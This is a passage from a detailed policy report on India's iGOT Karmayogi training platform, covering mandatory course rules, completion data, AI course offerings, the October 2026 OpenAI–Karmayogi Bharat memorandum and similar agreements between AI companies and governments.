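The order applies to all central government employees and to the All India Services, such as the Indian Administrative Service, whose officers work for both the central and state governments. It does not cover other state employees, who make up most of iGOT's users. It also does not cover contract workers, who usually have no annual appraisal, although a ministry can choose to include them. DoPT's *Extension of last date for Completion of Mandatory Courses and Comprehensive Assessment* (2026) reproduces the order in full.

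DoPT encouraged the staff of state-owned companies and autonomous public bodies to join iGOT, and pointed out that nothing in the order stopped a ministry from requiring them to take courses. *Centre Expands APAR-Linked iGOT Training to PSUs*, published by the news site The Secretariat in February 2026, quoted this clarification but went further than it, reporting that the government had extended the rule to these bodies.

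Employees must finish at least half of the six or more courses that their ministry prescribes. If the number is odd, they round up, so someone with seven courses must finish four. Courses completed in earlier years count.

Employees must also pass the comprehensive assessment, a one-hour test that their ministry sets on at least three of the prescribed courses. Under DoPT's guidelines from that August, they can take the test only after completing those courses (DoPT, 2025). An employee with six courses can therefore meet both requirements by completing only the three courses on the test and passing it. If each course lasts 30 minutes, the shortest DoPT allows, this takes 90 minutes of lessons and a one-hour test each year.

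The test has 48 to 50 questions worth 100 marks in total. In DoPT's example, 18 easy questions carry one mark each, 14 medium questions carry two, 10 difficult questions carry three, and six questions on "higher order thinking" carry four. Employees need half the marks in each section, lose nothing for wrong answers and can retake the test nine times. Ministries write a bank of 200 to 300 questions, which should require employees to apply what they learned and differ from the quizzes in the courses. Karmayogi Bharat offers AI-generated questions to ministries that want help.

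If every question had four options, an employee guessing blindly would have about a one in 100,000 chance of reaching half marks in all four sections. Retaking the test would help much more, as it does with OpenAI's badges. If the platform drew 48 questions at random from a bank of 250 each time, an employee would have seen about two-thirds of the bank after five attempts. DoPT defends the retakes as a way for people to review and learn from their mistakes. For tests within courses, the Capacity Building Commission has since asked for "remediation pathways, not retakes", meaning that people who fail should be sent back to the material they did not understand.

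### How the result reaches the appraisal

Central employees' appraisals are on an online system called SPARROW, which fetches each person's results from iGOT by matching email addresses. DoPT had wanted this link ready by the end of August 2025. On 3 March 2026 it asked ministries to make sure that staff used the same address on both systems. Its memorandum is attached to the Government of Puducherry's *Instructions regarding updation of Email ID on SPARROW and iGOT Karmayogi Portal* (2026). Employees whose results still do not appear can fetch them by entering their iGOT email address or mobile number in SPARROW.

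The appraisal form shows which prescribed courses the employee completed and whether they passed the test, but not how many attempts they needed. DoPT told staff that none of this directly affects their appraisal score, although all three superiors who handle an appraisal can see it. Neither the order nor the guidelines set a penalty for falling short, so "compulsory" here means that these superiors will see any gap. That probably worries an ambitious junior officer more than someone a year from retirement.

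### Three extensions

DoPT's timetable gave ministries until 31 August 2025 to choose courses, until 15 October to write questions and until 15 November to put the tests online. Employees would then have had four and a half months, until 31 March 2026.

At least one office ran well behind schedule. The Office of the Development Commissioner in the small-business ministry (MSME) approved its six courses on 27 November 2025, nearly three months late. On 5 March 2026, 26 days before the deadline, it was still dealing with the courses for the test, according to its *Identification and linkage of Courses for Comprehensive Assessment Framework* (2026).

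On 18 March, DoPT moved the deadline to 30 April without giving a reason. It then extended the deadline to 31 May because ministries and state governments had asked for more time, with many staff on election duty, according to DoPT's *Completion of Mandatory Courses on iGOT* (2026). The last change, to 30 June, matched the deadline to a later date for submitting appraisals, according to DoPT's *Further extension of deadline for completion of mandatory courses and Comprehensive Assessment* (2026). After each change, employees who submitted their self-appraisal before the new deadline had to finish their courses first.

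The next round has begun. On 1 September 2026, the Government of Puducherry's *iGOT Karmayogi* (2026) told the territory's All India Services officers to finish their courses and test before 31 March 2027. It asked them to complete all the courses identified for them and did not mention the 50% rule. Puducherry may have wanted more than the minimum.

### How many employees complied

DoPT's *Completion of Mandatory Courses and Comprehensive Assessment on iGOT Karmayogi platform* (2026) contains the only official completion figures, which are from 7 April 2026, a week after the original deadline. About 56% had completed three or more of the courses marked for appraisal, and about 18% had completed the comprehensive assessment, a rate DoPT called "significantly low". The document does not define the group these percentages refer to or give any headcounts.

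That group could be everyone the order covers, only those with an iGOT account, or only those whose ministry had given them a list of courses. If it were the 4.6 million central employees in the cabinet's 2020 estimate, about 2.6 million people would have completed three courses and about 830,000 would have completed the test. The numbers would be smaller for either of the narrower groups.

Some employees must complete more than three courses, such as those with eight prescribed courses, who need four, so the share who had met the course requirement may have been below 56%.

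Employees must finish at least three courses before they can sit the test, so roughly one in three of those who had finished three had also completed the test. It is more likely that many had not taken the test yet than that they found it hard, given the 50% pass mark, the nine retakes and the delay at offices like the small-business one. DoPT did not include the pass rate among people who sat the test, which would settle this.

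DoPT does not appear to have published figures for the final deadline of 30 June, so it is unclear whether most employees had complied after three more months or DoPT simply stopped extending the deadline.

### The learning week of April 2026

While central employees were catching up, the government ran a national learning week, SADHANA Saptah, for officials of all kinds. It was planned for 2 to 8 April but continued until 10 April. According to News On AIR's *SĀDHANA Saptah 2026 recorded over 3.18 crore course completions* (2026), more than 4.6 million employees completed at least one course and more than 3.3 million did over four hours of learning. These figures are more useful than most iGOT statistics because they are counts of people. iGOT had more than 15 million registered users at the time, so about three in ten completed a course.

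Those people completed 31.8 million courses, or almost seven each in nine days. Officials had completed just over 80 million courses in the platform's whole history up to that week, according to a government briefing from PIB (2026), so the week increased the total by about 40%. That pace, on top of a normal job, suggests that many of the courses were short or that people hurried through them. The Capacity Building Commission plans to monitor "fast-track completion" as a sign that people are complying with a requirement without engaging with the material.

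### The argument over online and compulsory learning

Several associations of government employees object to online-only training. They told The Secretariat that ministries' training centres are underused and that, more than five years after the pandemic, the government should bring back classroom courses. A representative of one union said it was better to hold courses "in a practical form and not just online". The Secretariat did not name the associations or the representative, so it is hard to judge how many employees share this view.

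The point applies especially to AI courses. Unlike a video or a multiple-choice quiz, a classroom trainer can notice that an official has typed a citizen's bank details into a request and explain the problem on the spot. Officials in remote offices with poor internet connections may also find an online course hard to finish.

The argument for online courses is that classroom training never reached most officials. Frontline workers, including teachers and police, accounted for 14.8 million of the completions in the learning week, and many were taking structured training for the first time. An online introduction followed by a practical session would address much of the associations' objection, but would cost more and need many trainers.

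Parts of the government seem to disagree about whether courses should be compulsory. In its quality framework, the Commission wants supervisors and departments to recommend relevant courses "without mandatory prescription", and describes iGOT's purpose as "civic formation, not compliance training". DoPT's order, however, requires prescribed courses, a deadline and a record in the appraisal.

Singh, the personnel minister, said at an awards ceremony after the learning week that officials were learning "out of professional commitment rather than compulsion", according to the Capacity Building Commission's *SADHANA Saptah felicitation ceremony held in New Delhi*. State and territorial governments accounted for nearly 80% of the completions that week, which supports his claim because most of their staff have no appraisal entry at stake.

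However, those staff may have felt pressure from above. The ceremony honoured the ministries, departments and states that had performed best, which gave managers a reason to push staff to take more courses. *SADHANA Saptah* (2026), a course list for the week, states that all government employees "shall complete" at least four hours of courses, but another list, *AI Daksh Program* (2026), states that they "are encouraged" to do so. An official who received the first list could reasonably have taken it as an order.

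### What independent reviews have found

The Commission bases its evaluation plans on the Kirkpatrick model, which lists four things a training programme can measure: whether learners liked a course, whether they learned anything, whether they behaved differently at work, and whether the organisation got better results. The Commission acknowledges that most training systems measure only the first two.

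There is little independent evidence on iGOT. *iGOT Karmayogi*, a 2026 review by sociology student Aditi P for the Indian think tank IMPRI, reports a search that found no audit of Mission Karmayogi by the national auditor or a parliamentary committee. One person's search could have missed an audit, but an audit of a programme this large would normally attract press coverage, so the finding is probably right. The review also cites no academic study that tested what officials had learned from iGOT courses.

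In January 2026 the national auditor's office (CAG) examined 125 Coursera courses offered on iGOT and recommended 12 to its own staff, according to its *online courses on iGOT Karmayogi and SWAYAM/SWAYAM Plus portals* (2026). The office chose courses on subjects suitable for auditors and did not test whether anyone learned from them.

The World Bank approved a $47 million loan for the programme in 2022, partly for monitoring and evaluation, and two of its staff worked on the Commission's quality framework. The Bank would have good access to data for a review, but it would be judging a programme it helped to pay for and design. Aditi P's review reports no World Bank finding on how much officials learned.

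Two encouraging results come from particular groups of staff. In the first, the Quality Council of India, a standards body set up by the government and industry, interviewed visitors to police stations in Puducherry before and after officers took Mission Karmayogi training. The share who were "very satisfied" rose from 24% to 66%. This is the most relevant kind of evidence because it comes from citizens, not the platform. But Aditi P describes no comparison with stations whose officers had not taken the training, so some of the rise could have come from other changes, such as a new commander or different visitors. Treating visitors courteously is also quite a different skill from checking a chatbot's draft.

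The other result comes from a survey of supervisors by the Indian Institute of Public Administration, a government-backed training institute. The supervisors reported that trained staff had become better at data analysis and at using digital government tools. Their opinion is more valuable than a quiz score because they see people's actual work, but they may also expect improvement from someone they have just sent on a course.

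In November 2024 a member of the Rajya Sabha asked whether the government had assessed the platform's effectiveness and what it had found about officials' skills. Singh replied that there had been an assessment, in DoPT's *Progress of the Karmayogi Bharat Platform* (2024). In February 2026 his ministry said that a third party had evaluated the whole programme and assessed its impact, as Central Chronicle reported. Aditi P could not find the evaluation's methods or results.

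The ministry also has performance indicators, but they mostly track whether the programme is running: how many users have joined, how many courses are available, how much people use the platform and whether ministries have set up training units. They would not show whether people who finished a course learned anything from it. Publishing the third-party evaluation would be the most useful step the government could take now.

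### How many AI courses iGOT has

On 11 March 2026 Singh told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that iGOT had 105 courses on "Artificial Intelligence and emerging technologies", GConnect reported. On 29 July the figure was 218, according to Deccan Chronicle. Singh gave both figures under the same label, so they appear to count the same thing, which would mean the total doubled in under five months.

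The real growth was probably smaller, because another minister's list two days after Singh's March reply already had 176 such courses. iGOT is unlikely to have added 71 courses in two days, so the two ministers probably defined the category differently or used data from different dates. Measured from 176, the increase to July was about a quarter. The whole iGOT catalogue grew by a similar proportion, from about 4,600 courses in early April to 5,600 in August, so AI and emerging technologies would have stayed at just under 4% of it.

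The category is also broad. In March, Singh listed subjects that included cybersecurity, as well as AI in farming, public health, education and office work. On 24 March the chief executive of Karmayogi Bharat spoke of about 20 "AI-focused" courses in 11 local languages, according to News On AIR's *DoP&T, Capacity Building Commission & Karmayogi Bharat to collectively organise week-long Sadhna* (2026). She was describing preparations for the learning week, so she may have meant only a selection of the AI courses. Someone looking for a general introduction to AI would have had far fewer than 105 courses to choose from.

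About 3.66 million people took at least one AI-related course during the learning week, or four in five of those who completed any course. The organisers had listed AI courses first, which probably explains much of the high uptake.

### The list of 24 March 2026

The website of the Tea Board, the government body that promotes and regulates India's tea industry, has a list of 19 recommended AI courses with no issuer named on it. The Tea Board probably passed on another body's list, because 15 of the courses appear in the same order and with the same lengths in *AI Daksh Program*, which was part of the learning week. DoPT, the Capacity Building Commission and Karmayogi Bharat organised the week together, so one of them most likely drew up the original list.

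The list did not make any AI course compulsory. It is titled "Indicative List of AI courses", and in Indian official usage "indicative" means suggested. An AI course becomes compulsory only when a ministry adds it to the training plan for a group of staff and marks it for appraisal. Even then, an employee can usually choose other courses to reach 50%, unless the ministry also includes the AI course in the comprehensive assessment. It is unclear how many ministries have prescribed an AI course.

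During the learning week, anyone who completed three AI courses received a badge with the title "AI Daksh", roughly "skilled in AI". The three shortest courses on the list take 2 hours and 22 minutes in total.

Fifteen of the 19 entries in the Tea Board list are on iGOT. They last between 44 minutes and 3 hours 50 minutes, with a median of 76 minutes. The IndiaAI Mission's *YUVA AI for All* appears twice, in English and in Hindi, so the 15 entries cover 14 different courses. Three come from IIT Madras and two from the Wadhwani Foundation. Microsoft supplies a Hindi course on the basics of AI, its uses and its ethics. OpenAI supplies none of the 14.

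The other four are on Coursera and take between 5 hours 25 minutes and 8 hours 40 minutes. The longest, Vanderbilt University's course on advanced prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for a chatbot), takes nearly seven times as long as the median iGOT course. Officials reach all four through the iGOT Marketplace, which opened on 26 December 2025, according to DoPT's *New features introduced on the iGOT Karmayogi platform* (2026).

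The difficulty ratings are not much help in choosing a course. The list rates 12 of the 15 iGOT courses as for beginners and three as intermediate. Two of the three, *Artificial Intelligence for Public Governance* and *Deep Tech and India*, were classed as beginners' courses in *SADHANA Saptah* a few days later.

### What an official could learn in 76 minutes

Karmayogi Bharat recommends covering one idea every 10 to 15 minutes, so a 76-minute course has room for five to seven ideas. That is enough to explain what a language model does, why its output sometimes includes made-up facts and which documents officials must not enter into it, and to let them practise writing one or two requests. An official who had never used a chatbot could learn from such a course how to draft a routine letter with one, and that the draft needs checking.

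The introductory courses are not long enough for officials to become good at checking AI answers. That takes repeated practice on the kind of file the official handles, preferably with a colleague who knows the right answer. A welfare clerk, for instance, would need to see several plausible but wrong answers about pension rules before learning where the errors tend to be. OpenAI's *AI Foundations* would not solve this problem, since it would be another introduction of about the same length.

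The choice of course also matters a great deal. To help officials choose, the Delhi government's training director, Anand (2026), sent departments a list of ten courses on 27 August 2026 and suggested who should take each one. Prime Minister Modi had said in June that iGOT's AI courses had become popular and had encouraged states to use them more.

| Course | Provider | Length | Delhi recommends it for |
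|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence for Karmayogis | Karmayogi Bharat and Fractal | 1 h 34 min | all officers, as a first course |
| Introduction to Artificial Intelligence | IIT Madras | 1 h 2 min | section officers, inspectors and similar |
| Fundamentals of Generative Artificial Intelligence | IIT Madras | 58 min | under secretaries and officers who use AI for drafting and analysis |
| Large Language Models | IIT Hyderabad | 1 h 31 min | officers interested in generative AI and ChatGPT |
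| AI in Government | Indian Institute of Science | 1 h 16 min | policymakers and administrative officers |
| Artificial Intelligence for Public Governance | Kyndryl and the Data Security Council of India | 2 h 42 min | senior officers and decision-makers |
| Core Areas of Artificial Intelligence | IIT Madras | 45 min | mid-level officers who want technical understanding |
| Deep Tech and India | ORF, a think tank | 53 min | senior officers in technology policy |
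| YUVA AI for All | IndiaAI Mission | 3 h 50 min | beginners who want a thorough grounding |
| AI Using Google Bard and ChatGPT for Beginners | Invest India | 25 min | beginners who want practical experience |

Nine of the ten were also on the March list. Delhi's advice is useful because the titles alone can mislead. An official who chose *Deep Tech and India* because it was short would spend 53 minutes on a subject Delhi considers relevant to technology policy, but might have needed help with drafting.

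The tenth course is the only one with ChatGPT in its title, and Delhi recommends it for practical experience. The course refers to Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024, two and a half years before Delhi sent out the list, so at least part of it is out of date. It is also five minutes too short for a ministry to prescribe under DoPT's rules.

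## The memorandum of October 2026

In October 2026, Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would supply material from OpenAI Academy and Karmayogi Bharat would offer it to officials through iGOT. The public record contains no other concrete commitment from the agreement. OpenAI had promised much the same to the Indian government in June 2025, but the 2026 promise was to Karmayogi Bharat, the company that runs iGOT.

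### What the two parties announced

The parties issued a joint press release on 21 October, and the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) reported the agreement the same day. According to the PTI report published by Rediff, the collaboration will bring the Academy's "capacity-building resources" into iGOT for central and state government staff. The press release in Odisha Diary uses similar words and adds that the material will support "continuous learning and professional development across government".

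"Resources" could mean all 14 of the Academy's courses, a handful of videos, or recordings of its online events. iGOT already had 218 courses on AI and emerging technologies in July, so adding all 14 would increase that total by only about 6%.

iGOT also had a course on ChatGPT before the memorandum. A circular from the Delhi Development Authority (2024) listed *ChatGPT and Generative AI tools for Government Officials*, a one-hour course made by the Wadhwani Foundation. OpenAI knows its own product better than such providers do and can correct a lesson as soon as the product changes, though the Wadhwani Foundation's course has the advantage of being written for government staff.

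In the rest of the announcement, the parties say they hope officials will use AI confidently and responsibly, and turn what they learn into "better public outcomes". Chhavi Bhardwaj, the chief executive of Karmayogi Bharat, stressed that officials will need practical AI skills as governance changes. Pragya Misra of OpenAI India spoke of the chance to build practical ability among 17 million government employees.

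Neither party appears to have said how it would measure better outcomes. The government had avoided a similar question in March, when a member of the Lok Sabha asked for timelines and measurable results for AI in decision-making, public services and complaint handling. Jitendra Singh, the personnel minister, answered that AI training had high priority and that iGOT was delivering it, according to GConnect. A ministry could compare how many days pension complaints take, and how many replies contain a mistake, before and after its clerks are trained.

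### Who could use the material, and how they would reach it

The agreement covers both central and state government employees, and state employees make up most of iGOT's users. Contract workers and local government staff with accounts would presumably see the material too, unless Karmayogi Bharat restricts it.

No public information suggests that anyone will have to take an OpenAI course. *AI Foundations* would meet DoPT's conditions for a prescribed course, but a ministry that chose it would need iGOT to record who had finished it. Whether iGOT can do so depends on how the material is added to the platform.

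The simplest arrangement for learners would be an ordinary iGOT course, with results that go straight into their training history. But OpenAI would have to prepare a special version, which could go out of date, like the iGOT course that still refers to Bard.

Karmayogi Bharat could instead list the courses on the iGOT Marketplace and send officials to OpenAI's own site. Marketplace courses are free to iGOT users "subject to threshold Karma Points", according to the official memo in StaffNews' *O.M. dated 20.01.2026 reg. New features introduced on the iGOT Karmayogi platform* (2026), so a newcomer might have to finish other courses before opening OpenAI's. The memo describes Marketplace courses as coming from universities, but companies can offer them too, as Google did with the cybersecurity course on the Tea Board's list.

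The Marketplace looks quicker for OpenAI, which could keep the courses on its own site and update them there. It would be worse for a junior clerk with few Karma Points and no ChatGPT account.

Whichever option the parties choose, Karmayogi Bharat could also include an OpenAI course in one of iGOT's "specializations", which the memo describes as structured series of courses for particular roles. AI is one of the subjects. A series could begin with OpenAI's lesson on giving a chatbot useful background, then move to an Indian lesson on which files officials must not share with it. This would fill the main gap in the Academy's courses for Indian officials without OpenAI having to rewrite anything.

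### The terms that are not public

Neither party appears to have published the memorandum. Its terms on money, duration, targets, languages, learners' data, exclusivity and access to ChatGPT do not seem to be public either.

Money is probably a minor issue. OpenAI already gives the Academy's courses to anyone with a ChatGPT account, so it is unlikely to charge the Indian government for them. But it is unclear who will pay for translation, Indian examples and reviewers' time. The agreement also seems unlikely to be exclusive, since Karmayogi Bharat already offers courses from Microsoft, Google and others and would gain little by shutting them out.

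The lack of a target is more serious, because outsiders cannot tell whether the parties are on schedule. The parties do not seem to have published a number of courses or learners, or a starting date. Karmayogi Bharat's agreement with the tribal affairs ministry, which Hindustan Times reported a week earlier, did have a target of 154,000 volunteers. It is also unclear how long the memorandum with OpenAI lasts, so outsiders cannot tell when a failure to publish would become a broken promise.

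The number of state employees who can follow the courses will depend on the languages offered. iGOT had "multilingual support in 23 languages" in January 2026, according to the Capacity Building Commission (2026). That may refer more to the platform's menus and translation tools than to its courses, and it is unclear whether a video made in English will have Marathi speech or subtitles, for example.

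Access to ChatGPT is the gap that most directly affects Bhardwaj's and Misra's hopes for practical skills. The announcement concerns training material, and there is no sign that OpenAI will give officials ChatGPT licences, as it did for Indian educational institutions. Without licences, many learners would practise on free personal accounts. Some could not practise at the office at all, because the finance ministry's instruction and other security rules would still apply.

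A citizen could request the memorandum's text under India's Right to Information Act of 2005, which covers bodies that the government owns. Karmayogi Bharat could withhold parts as commercially confidential, but that would be harder to justify for the number of courses or the languages than for a price.

### What OpenAI could learn about the officials

If the training were an ordinary iGOT course, Karmayogi Bharat would hold the records and could give OpenAI only totals, such as how many people had passed. If it ran on OpenAI's own site, OpenAI or its contractor would hold each learner's account details and test results. If the exercises used ChatGPT, OpenAI would also receive whatever learners typed, including details of any real problems from their work.

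Experts raised the issue of learners' data when OpenAI first brought the Academy to India. Gupta (2025) interviewed three of them for *OpenAI Academy Must Pair AI Access With Strong Data Privacy, Ethical Safeguards*. Ajay Sharma, a specialist in AI governance, wanted OpenAI to ask learners to opt in, let them withdraw later and publish a notice explaining what it did with their data. Sakshar Duggal, a lawyer who works on cybercrime and data, wanted separate consent for each use of the data, not consent bundled with general use of the platform. Duggal also wanted OpenAI to anonymise data by default and keep detailed logs of who had looked at it. Karnnika Seth, also a lawyer, called the Academy "apt and timely" but asked for the same kind of informed consent.

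They were talking mostly about students, who can close the page. Consent works less well for officials, who cannot easily refuse when their ministry has prescribed the course. When the Lok Sabha asked in March how the government would protect personal data as it adopted AI, Singh pointed to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and its requirement for "free, specific, informed" consent. The Act also lets employers process some staff data for employment purposes without consent. That could plausibly cover a ministry checking who has passed a test, but would be hard to extend to a supplier studying officials' answers for its own ends.

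The parties could settle most of this with a short public statement about which records go to OpenAI, how long the company keeps them and whether it may use them to train models.

### How it compares with the June 2025 memorandum

| | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian signatory | IndiaAI Mission, under MeitY | Karmayogi Bharat, which runs iGOT |
| Audience | students, developers, teachers, civil servants, non-profit leaders and small business owners | central and state government staff |
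| Material for officials | OpenAI's educational content | OpenAI Academy resources |
| Route to officials | OpenAI provides content for iGOT to host | material becomes available through iGOT |
| Languages | English and Hindi, then four more | none announced |
| Other promises | workshops, hackathons, API credits, teacher training | none reported |
| Target for officials | none | none |

The memorandum's central promise repeats one from June 2025, when OpenAI undertook to provide content "to be hosted on the iGOT Karmayogi platform" for training government officials, according to the PTI report in LatestLY. The newer wording is slightly weaker, since material can be available "through" iGOT without being hosted on it. The change may only reflect how different people write press releases, but it leaves room for a link to OpenAI's site. The second announcement also seems to offer less on languages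 than the first, which had at least named Hindi.

The most important new element of the memorandum is that Karmayogi Bharat signed it. Karmayogi Bharat can publish a course on iGOT itself, tell OpenAI what format it needs, find reviewers and add the course to a series.

Another agreement from the summer of 2025 suggests that this makes a difference. Karmayogi Bharat signed a memorandum with the DPI Academy on 30 July, according to Artha Global (2025), one of the two organisations behind the academy. This was eight weeks after OpenAI signed with the IndiaAI Mission. The academy teaches officials about digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. Its first course, on the fundamentals, went live on iGOT after the signing.

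One example is weak evidence, though. The DPI Academy had planned its courses for civil servants from the start, whereas OpenAI has a general catalogue to adapt. The academy's chairperson was also a former secretary of MeitY, who would have known how to get things done in government. The comparison supports the view that the first promise was delayed because the wrong party signed it, but it fits equally well with the view that OpenAI had no suitable course to offer.

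OpenAI may also have been focused elsewhere in 2025. Its invitation to the launch event, *Future Skills for India*, described equipping "students, developers, and mission-driven organizations" but did not mention civil servants. Officials were one of many audiences in the first agreement, while the second memorandum appears to be only about them. OpenAI and Karmayogi Bharat will therefore have fewer other commitments to point to if no course appears.

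Two practical changes since June 2025 also make the promise easier to keep: OpenAI now has structured courses, and iGOT has the Marketplace.

### What the figure of 17 million means

The 17 million figure Misra cited is the number of people registered on iGOT. Deccan Chronicle reported that the government was already giving that figure in July, so none of those people joined because of OpenAI. The figure is the largest audience the material could have on the platform today, not a target, a forecast or a count of people who have asked for AI training.

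According to the Capacity Building Commission, iGOT users had completed just over 70 million courses by January 2026. The catalogue had about 3,700 courses the month before, which gives a rough average of 19,000 completions per course, or one for every 900 people now registered. If OpenAI published all 14 Academy courses and each matched that average, they would have about 265,000 completions in total, by a smaller number of people because some would complete more than one course.

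A beginner's course from a well-known company would probably attract more learners than the average suggests, especially if ministries promoted it. In the learning week of April 2026, 3.66 million people took at least one AI-related course. But a national campaign for dozens of courses produced that turnout, and OpenAI would have to share any similar surge with Microsoft, IIT Madras and other providers. A few hundred thousand learners in the first year would be a good result for OpenAI's introductory course, though more than nine in ten registered users would still not have taken it.

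### Since the announcement

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of an OpenAI course on iGOT under the memorandum, or of enrolment figures, an official reply about it or published criticism of it. Six weeks is a short time to adapt, review and publish a course, so this is not yet evidence that the second promise has stalled as the first did.

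## What AI companies offer governments and what they gain

OpenAI's memorandum with Karmayogi Bharat is one of many recent agreements in which AI companies offer governments training, free credits or cheap access to their tools. The companies seldom charge for the training, and probably hope that departments will later pay to use the tools in their daily work. In the United States, OpenAI has already moved from a nominal price to charging for usage. There is little evidence that training has steered officials in India towards OpenAI's products, though it may be too early to tell.

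### Nine agreements since August 2025

| Date | Government body | Company | What the company offers | Who pays | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | US General Services Administration (GSA) | OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and training | each agency, $1 for a year | yes, as purchase terms |
| Dec 2025 | Odisha | OpenAI | training, API credits, perhaps an assistant for officials | OpenAI for the credits; otherwise not reported | not reported |
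| Feb 2026 | Karmayogi Bharat | Google | cloud hosting, digitised training material, more languages | not reported | not reported |
| May 2026 | Singapore | OpenAI | a laboratory, technical jobs, workshops | OpenAI, more than S$300 million | memorandum, so probably not |
| Aug 2026 | Gujarat | Automation Anywhere | money for AI training | the company, about 1 billion rupees | memorandum, so probably not |
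| Sept 2026 | GSA | OpenAI | ChatGPT with no licence fee and half-price usage | each agency, for what it uses | yes, but no agency has to buy |
| Oct 2026 | Karmayogi Bharat | OpenAI | OpenAI Academy material | not public | memorandum, so probably not |
| Nov 2026 | Chile | OpenAI | training for civil servants, advice for start-ups | not settled | no |
| Dec 2026 | Karnataka | Anthropic | AI training, at first for 1,000 students | not reported | not reported |

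Only the American agreements have published prices. Most of the others describe what the two sides hope to do, and it is often unclear who would pay for any working service that resulted.

### Agreements with Indian governments

OpenAI's agreement with Odisha goes further than its memorandum with Karmayogi Bharat. According to Convergence Now's *Odisha Brings OpenAI into Colleges and State Departments for AI Training*, OpenAI would train college students online and hold separate sessions for senior and mid-level officials. The officials would learn how AI can help with documents, analysis and routine administration, and where to be careful with it. OpenAI would also give the state's IT department API credits so departments could try building their own tools. One of the first projects under consideration was a "Government Productivity Co-Pilot" built on ChatGPT, which would help officials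 with daily tasks and leave decisions to them.

This combination matters commercially because officials would learn on OpenAI's product, and their department would then use free credits for OpenAI's models to build an assistant that runs on ChatGPT. When the credits ran out, the department would have to pay or rebuild the assistant. The Karmayogi Bharat memorandum, as announced, covers only the training.

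In December 2025, Odisha's IT secretary, Vishal Dev, announced the OpenAI partnership and another with Tata Consultancy Services to improve the state's electronic file system, according to The Week's *Odisha committed to AI-led governance* (2025). He also previewed a chatbot for officials called Sushasan Sah'AI'Yak, a pun on the words for "good governance helper". It is unclear whether this is the ChatGPT-based assistant.

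Google has a much deeper role in iGOT than OpenAI does. Quigley (2026), in *Announcing America-India Connect and new investments to advance global AI access*, described Google Cloud as the platform's "primary cloud partner", so iGOT runs largely on Google's infrastructure. Google also committed to making old training material searchable and gradually offering content in more than 18 Indian languages. If that works, a competitor's technology could widen the audience for OpenAI's mostly English courses.

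Google called this a "landmark partnership" in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) and announced it with undersea cables linked to its $15 billion investment in Indian AI infrastructure. Neither announcement gives a price or a contract length. Hosting a platform of this size is expensive, so Karmayogi Bharat probably pays for it, perhaps at a discount. Google's figure of "over 20 million public servants" is close to the cabinet's estimate of all Indian officials and well above the number registered on iGOT at the time.

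A cloud host is also much harder to replace than a course. Karmayogi Bharat could quickly remove an OpenAI course from iGOT, but moving millions of accounts and training records to another cloud would be slow and risky. Google's hosting is therefore a greater reason for concern about iGOT's dependence on American companies than OpenAI's videos are.

In August 2026 Gujarat signed a 10-year memorandum with Automation Anywhere, an American company that makes software for automating office work. The company would provide about 1 billion rupees for AI training and related activities, according to Prokerala's *Gujarat signs 10-year MoU with tech firm* (2026). That is about a fifth of what the cabinet set aside for the first five years of Mission Karmayogi, but government employees would share it with students, small businesses and start-ups.

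Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with talks in Karnataka. The state's chief minister, D K Shivakumar, met a delegation led by the company's Michael Sellitto on 6 August 2026, and the two sides agreed only to keep talking, according to *Karnataka-Anthropic AI Collaboration* (2026). They discussed offering Claude certification through the state's skills programme and setting up working groups to find uses for AI in each department, according to The Pioneer's *Karnataka govt, Anthropic discuss long-term AI partnership across key sectors* (2026). They also discussed keeping government data on servers inside the state.

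Four months later, the talks had led to an initiative. Colleges will first train 1,000 students in AI skills, with a focus on women, according to Rediff's *Karnataka Teams Up With Anthropic For AI Skill Development* (2026). The state and Anthropic will also explore using AI in government databases, public services, traffic management and digital forensics. Anthropic's plans for an Indian laboratory became public a day after that report, and the laboratory's first projects could include government portals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026). Anthropic is therefore approaching the same government customers as OpenAI, but its first trainees in Karnataka will be students rather than officials.

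### OpenAI's agreements abroad

The American agreements show how a cheap introductory offer can become a paid service. In August 2025 OpenAI offered every federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations, for $1 (GSA, 2025). The offer included introductory training for federal employees and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. MeriTalk reported that the offer was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

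OpenAI announced the next agreement 20 days before that date, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). By then more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT. Under the new terms, OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage until the end of 2028. State, local and tribal governments can get the same terms, so about 23 million public employees are eligible. OpenAI also promises webinars, help controlling spending and an expanded Government Academy.

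GSA says agencies have no minimum order and pay only for what they use. The cost depends on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so an office that uses ChatGPT to summarise long files all day pays more than one that uses it to draft an occasional letter. OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* states that "Each agency places and funds its own order". If the discount ended in December 2028 and standard prices had not changed, the bill for an agency with the same usage would double.

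In Singapore, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to the country's AI industry under a memorandum with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The company will open an applied AI laboratory there, its first outside the United States, and create more than 200 technical roles over several years. The agreement also includes an Academy chapter with workshops for educators, and locally adapted material for SkillsFuture, the national adult learning programme.

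Many of the new staff will be engineers who work inside other organisations to help them use OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) listed public services among the laboratory's priorities, and its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, spoke for the company in the announcement. Singapore gets jobs and technical help, and the work of the 200 or more staff is likely to increase demand for OpenAI's products.

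Chile's memorandum of 17 November 2026 is the closest to the Indian agreement. According to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and the science ministry will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork and training civil servants to use it safely. Start-ups could also get technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set the goals and the first work plan later. OpenAI said the memorandum "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". Neither OpenAI nor Karmayogi Bharat appears to have said this publicly about the Indian agreement.

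The US government also has an interest in OpenAI's agreement with Chile. Constantin reports that a Commerce Department programme, which helps American AI companies win business abroad, backed the memorandum. Malta arranged with OpenAI to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, and Abu Dhabi signed four deals with the company in November covering government permits and investments.

### OpenAI's business in India

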